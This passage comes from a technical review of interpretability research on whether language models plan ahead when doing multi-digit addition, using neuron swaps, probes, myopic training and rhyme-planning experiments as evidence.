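| Olmo 2 7B | Tens | −83.2 | +42.6 | 54% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Hundreds | −77.8 | +37.4 | 51.5% |

In every row, the intended answer gains more than any other mixture of digits from the two results, which is good evidence that the groups affect different digits. But the swaps are far from precise. In Llama-3-8B, 25 to 30 points of probability go to answers that are not a mixture of the two results. The table also somewhat overstates the effects, because the researchers report results at the threshold that worked best for each group.

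About 60% of the neurons in the layers that matter in Llama-3-8B belong to one of these groups, so the groups are not small, specialised circuits. Not all of the neurons represent a result. In the units group, one neuron responds when the result is even and another when its last digit is 6, but a third responds when the second operand ends in 2. A neuron needs only to be sensitive to the operand digits to get a high Fisher score. The swaps therefore show that information about the units column passes through the units neurons on its way to the answer, but not that those neurons have already added the two digits.

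The researchers also tested whether copying a column's neurons transfers its carry as well as its digit. They copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 572 if only the digit moves, and 582 if the carry moves too. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. Copying the tens neurons from 347 + 482 = 829 into the same sum mostly favoured answers like 528, not 628. *Modular Arithmetic* concludes that the model probably handles carries elsewhere.

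How the researchers selected the neurons may also have contributed to this result. They searched for them using 1,000 sums, none of which contains a carry. A neuron that is active only when a column adds up to 10 or more would have been inactive throughout, so it would have scored close to zero and been left out of the swap.

### Moving a carry in Gemma

At the equals sign, Gemma 2 9B has to choose only the hundreds digit. Information about the operands reaches that position around layer 28. *Modular Arithmetic* found a hundreds group in this model that covers 70% to 90% of each layer from layer 28 on. The tens group is large from layer 28 to layer 31 and then shrinks sharply, and there is no units group.

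Baeumel and colleagues used the tens neurons to test for lookahead. In 200 samples, they copied these neurons' activity in layers 28 to 31 from a sum whose tens column carries, such as 347 + 482 = 829, into one whose tens column doesn't, such as 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of the original hundreds digit, 5 in this example, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher, 6, rose by 48.8 points.

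Nearly all of the lost probability went to 6, as it should if the swap adds a carry to the original 5. The hundreds and tens groups may overlap in these layers, so the swap could also have copied information about the hundreds column. That should have favoured 7 or 8, because in 347 + 482 the hundreds digits add up to 7 and the answer begins with 8. The shift to 6 is therefore strong causal evidence that the next column's carry affects the digit Gemma is writing.

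Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the tens neurons implement the one-digit lookahead (H1). The experiment supports a lookahead of at least one column, but it can't show that the lookahead ends there. Any correct method of adding from left to right, including one that resolves every cascade, also needs the carry from the next column.

The swap also doesn't show what form the signal takes. In 347 + 482, the tens digits add up to 12, and the numbers formed by the last two digits, 47 and 82, add up to 129. Either sum is enough to predict a carry into the hundreds. The tens neurons might contain the sum of the tens digits, the carry itself or a rough estimate of how far the two-digit sum exceeds 100.

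About half of the original digit's probability remains after the swap. It was presumably close to 100% before, since Gemma gets 98.5% of carry-free sums right. Some may remain because information about the tens also travels by another route, such as neurons below the threshold, later layers or attention. The published figures are averages, so it is also possible that the swap works completely on half of the sums and fails on the rest.

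The same neurons would allow a direct test for cascades. The base could be 147 + 251 = 398 and the source 147 + 255 = 402. The tens digits add up to 9 in both sums, but only the source has a carry from the units. If the tens neurons contain only the tens column sum, copying them from the source to the base should leave the hundreds digit at 3. If they also contain the carry from the units, the hundreds digit should change to 4.

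The absence of a units group does not answer the question. The hundreds digit can depend on the units only through a carry, and the search for neurons used sums in which the units never carry. The search would therefore have missed a neuron dedicated to this carry, however important that neuron is in ordinary sums.

Three more comparisons would strengthen the original result. Copying tens neurons from a sum with different tens digits but no carry should leave the hundreds digit unchanged, and copying them from a carry-free sum into one with a carry should lower it by 1. Swapping a random group of neurons of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network.

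### Stored for later, or merely useful later?

Probes can find later tokens in ordinary text as well as in sums. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took the hidden state at one token in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model, and tried to recover the tokens that the model would write after the next one.

One study trained linear models on 100,000 hidden states, and also transplanted hidden states into unrelated prompts to see what the model would write there. The best method transplanted the state into a prompt made of ten learned vectors, tuned to bring out the later tokens. It matched the model's own later token more than 48% of the time at its best layer. A simple table of which token usually follows which was right 20% of the time for the token after next.

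These figures come from favourable cases, because Pal and colleagues used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The transplant method also supplies the correct tokens in between, so the text already contains "New" when the method has to produce "York". The method's accuracy on the token after next was 26% where GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% where it was above 90%.

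One of their examples is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". If a hidden state leads to "New" because the text is about New York, a probe can also predict "York" from it, even if no part of the network specifically prepares the second word.

Sums are a cleaner case because the leading digit of a random sum gives almost no information about the digits after it. If a probe can read the units digit, the model's knowledge of the first digit could not alone explain that. The units digit could still be a side effect of the arithmetic needed to choose the first digit.

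Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate two reasons why a hidden state might help with later tokens:

- **Pre-caching:** training has led the model to compute something at this position that helps later predictions, even if it is irrelevant to the current one.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the model computes what it needs for the current token, and the same information turns out to be useful later.

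The difference comes from training. Let ℓ_j be the prediction error at position j, and let θ_i be the network's weights as used at position i. Training changes the weights according to the sum of the gradients ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i over all i and all j ≥ i. The terms with j > i adjust the computation at one position to reduce errors at later ones. In what they call myopic training, Wu and colleagues remove only these terms. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training no longer shapes those states to help predict later tokens. The resulting loss of accuracy, the "myopia gap", measures how much pre-caching helps.

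The first experiment uses a task that is very hard without pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a yes-or-no signal. It has to return x_n if the signal is "no", and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is "yes". Computing each sine when its number arrives is much easier than computing ten at once. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary two-layer models reached errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic ones stayed between 0.97 and 1.26.

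Linear probes found sin(10x_n) in the ordinary models at position n, before it was needed. A linear probe could not have computed the sine from x_n, because the two have almost no linear relationship, so in this task the result is good evidence that the models computed it. The models stored the sine even when "yes" signals came only 1% of the time. At that rate, about 90% of the stored values are never used.

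On ordinary text, by contrast, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained myopically kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. Its prediction error was 3.40, compared with 3.28 for ordinary training and 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier positions. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models gain from earlier text.

The gap grew with size in Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models pre-cache more. That comparison is harder to interpret because every Pythia run started from a model that had already been trained normally.

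In a single-digit model at the equals sign of 147 + 255, the carry from the units would be a breadcrumb, because the model needs it to write the 4 and can use it again to write the 0. The units digit, 2, does not help with the 4. If a probe could read the 2 there, the model might be pre-caching it, or the 2 might be a by-product of adding 7 and 5 to find the carry. Comparing ordinary and myopic training on the same sums could separate these explanations. If the units digit stayed readable after myopic training, the model would not need pre-caching to produce it.

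Neither term applies to Llama's three-digit answers, because all three digits are in the token that the model is about to write. But the running totals that Chen and colleagues decoded at plus signs would count as pre-caching if the model computed them there.

### Two conditions for planning

A stored digit could satisfy Wu and colleagues' definition of pre-caching without being a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reserve the term "latent planning" for an internal representation of a later token or concept that meets two causal conditions:

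1. It causes the model to write that token or concept, at least one token after the next. They call this forward planning.
2. It causes the model to write a context that fits the planned token. They call this backward planning.

Both conditions require more than decodability. If a model always writes the same token, or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict tokens far ahead even though the task requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also consider "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". This would satisfy the first condition but not the second, because the model doesn't need to know the city to write "is".

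The article in "an accountant" is a simple case where both conditions can hold. It comes before the noun but depends on it. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", preceded by a similar completed sentence. They then broke the feed-forward activity into features, which are learned patterns that ideally each correspond to one concept, and looked for features related to the coming noun.

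Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off the features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold in cases the models had got wrong made it more likely. The same changes had almost no effect when the right article was "a", which is much more common. The features therefore seem to matter mainly when the planned noun needs a different article from the one the model usually chooses.

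In the same paper, Hanna and Ameisen warn about probes. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduces an animal. A small nonlinear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear. In Llama-3-8B, it reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy averaged over the animals) of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer except the first.

They then replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to another animal. This produced the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and usually the animal did not change. The probe had found information that predicts the animal but has little influence on it from that position.

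This result rules out the simple reading that the model stores its choice at the last token and later looks it up there. The models may still have chosen an animal in advance, because the rest of the prompt stayed in place and a model could choose the same animal again from the first sentence. Hanna and Ameisen also acknowledge that several features may have to change together.

### Which part of a sum could be a plan?

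The conditions apply differently to different quantities in a sum. When a single-digit model is about to write the 4 of 402, the 0 and the 2 are far enough ahead to count as planned tokens. The question is whether a representation of either one could also help determine the 4.

| What the hidden state might contain for 147 + 255 | Can it determine a later digit? | Can it determine the 4? |
|---|---|---|
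| The units digit, s_0 = 2 | Yes, the 2 | No, since 392 also ends in 2 |
| The carry from the units, c_1 = 1 | Yes, 0 instead of 9 in the tens | Yes, because the tens digits add up to 9 |
| The carry into the hundreds, c_2 = 1 | Only because the tens digits add up to 9 | Yes |
| The tens total with its carry, T_1 = 10 | Yes, the 0 | Yes |

The units digit is unlikely to serve as a plan in this sense. A model could store the 2 at the equals sign and retrieve it two tokens later, which would satisfy the first condition, but the 2 does little to help it choose earlier digits that fit. A successful probe for s_0 could therefore be detecting a stored result even if the model does no backward planning.

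The carry into the hundreds, by contrast, affects the 4 directly, but the 4 is the next token, and the model won't write the carry later. Baeumel and colleagues' experiment on Gemma shows this kind of influence. "Lookahead" describes it well because the model uses input from a column whose answer digit comes later. Calling it planning would stretch the term, since the model could use the carry without representing any later part of its answer.

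The tens total is the best candidate because it determines both the carry into the hundreds and the tens digit, which the model writes next. For 147 + 255, a tens total of 10 means the result starts with 40, while a total of 9 would mean it starts with 39. Similarly, the noun in "an accountant" determines the article before it. When the tens digits add up to 9, even a representation of the result's tens digit would be enough, because it reveals the carry.

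Correct answers can't show that a model works this way, because it could compute the 4 from the operands and then use the operands again to compute the 0. Showing that it does requires a single intervention that changes both digits.

Baeumel and colleagues could obtain this evidence by letting Gemma continue writing after their swap. Suppose copying the activity of the tens neurons from 347 + 482 into 347 + 231 changes the first digit of the answer from 5 to 6. If Gemma next writes 7, it has probably recomputed the tens digit from the operands. If it writes 2, the tens digit of 347 + 482, the swapped activity has influenced a later token as well as the current one. That result would come close to meeting both conditions.

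The closest result comes from multiplication, where Satariyan and colleagues sometimes changed a digit by replacing the hidden state before the previous digit. The carry they moved is probably what Wu and colleagues call a breadcrumb, since the model also needs it for the previous digit.

### A readable signal that the model does not use

Rhyme is one of the few tasks where probes and interventions have been compared on the same models. In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the first line restricts the last word of the second. A model could compute a rhyme at the line break and store it there, or compute it only at the end of the second line by attending to the first line's last word.

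In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested both possibilities in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that the model itself wrote at the end of the second line, then tested the probes on 200 more couplets. On average, this word came about eight tokens after the line break.

In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word clearly better than probes at the tokens that followed. The advantage grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. These results do not by themselves show that all three families learn to plan their rhymes as they grow.

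Ma and Rui then replaced the first line's hidden states with those from a line that ended in a different sound. For example, they replaced the states for a line ending in "fright" with those for one ending in "fear" and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear".

| Position where they replaced the states, in all layers | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of the first line | 85% | 76% | 75% |
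| Line break | 67% | 1% | 2% |

The percentages show how often the second line took the new rhyme. At the line break, the rate was at most 7% in each of the other 13 models. Only Gemma-3-27B appears to use what it stores there. In the other large models, the rhyme can be read at the line break, but the models take it from the word itself. The tests used only five pairs of lines, with 20 generated endings each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

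In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they changed only the information that these heads carry from the last word to the line break, the new rhyme appeared in 57% of cases, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the best single layer. Replacing any one head had no measurable effect, so testing heads one at a time would have missed this route.

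Even this route meets only the condition for forward planning. It shows that the stored rhyme influences the last word, but not that the words before it prepare for that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tested for such preparation in their own couplet experiments on Qwen-3. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fitted the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

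In a sum, the equals sign corresponds to the line break, and the operands correspond to the rhyming word. When a single-digit model reaches the last digit, it can use anything it stored at the equals sign, but it can also look back at the operands and add the units. Being able to read s_0 at the equals sign would therefore not show where the final digit comes from. Dalton's experiments on Olmo-3-7B suggest that readable carries may be just as misleading.

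An experiment modeled on the couplet study could test where the model gets the units digit, without using a probe. With 141 + 251 = 392 as the base and 143 + 251 = 394 as the source, the experiment would replace the base's hidden states at the equals sign with the source's in every layer. Both answers begin with 3 and 9, so the replacement should not change the first two digits. If the model's answer still ends with 2, the model has most likely gone back to the operands. If it ends with 4, information about the units has passed through the equals sign, either as a finished digit or as copies of the operand digits.

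Even with a 2, the model might store the digit at the equals sign but give priority to the operands. Researchers could check this by also preventing the last step from attending to the operands. If the model still writes the right digit, the tokens after the operands hold enough information to produce it, even if the model does not normally rely on them.
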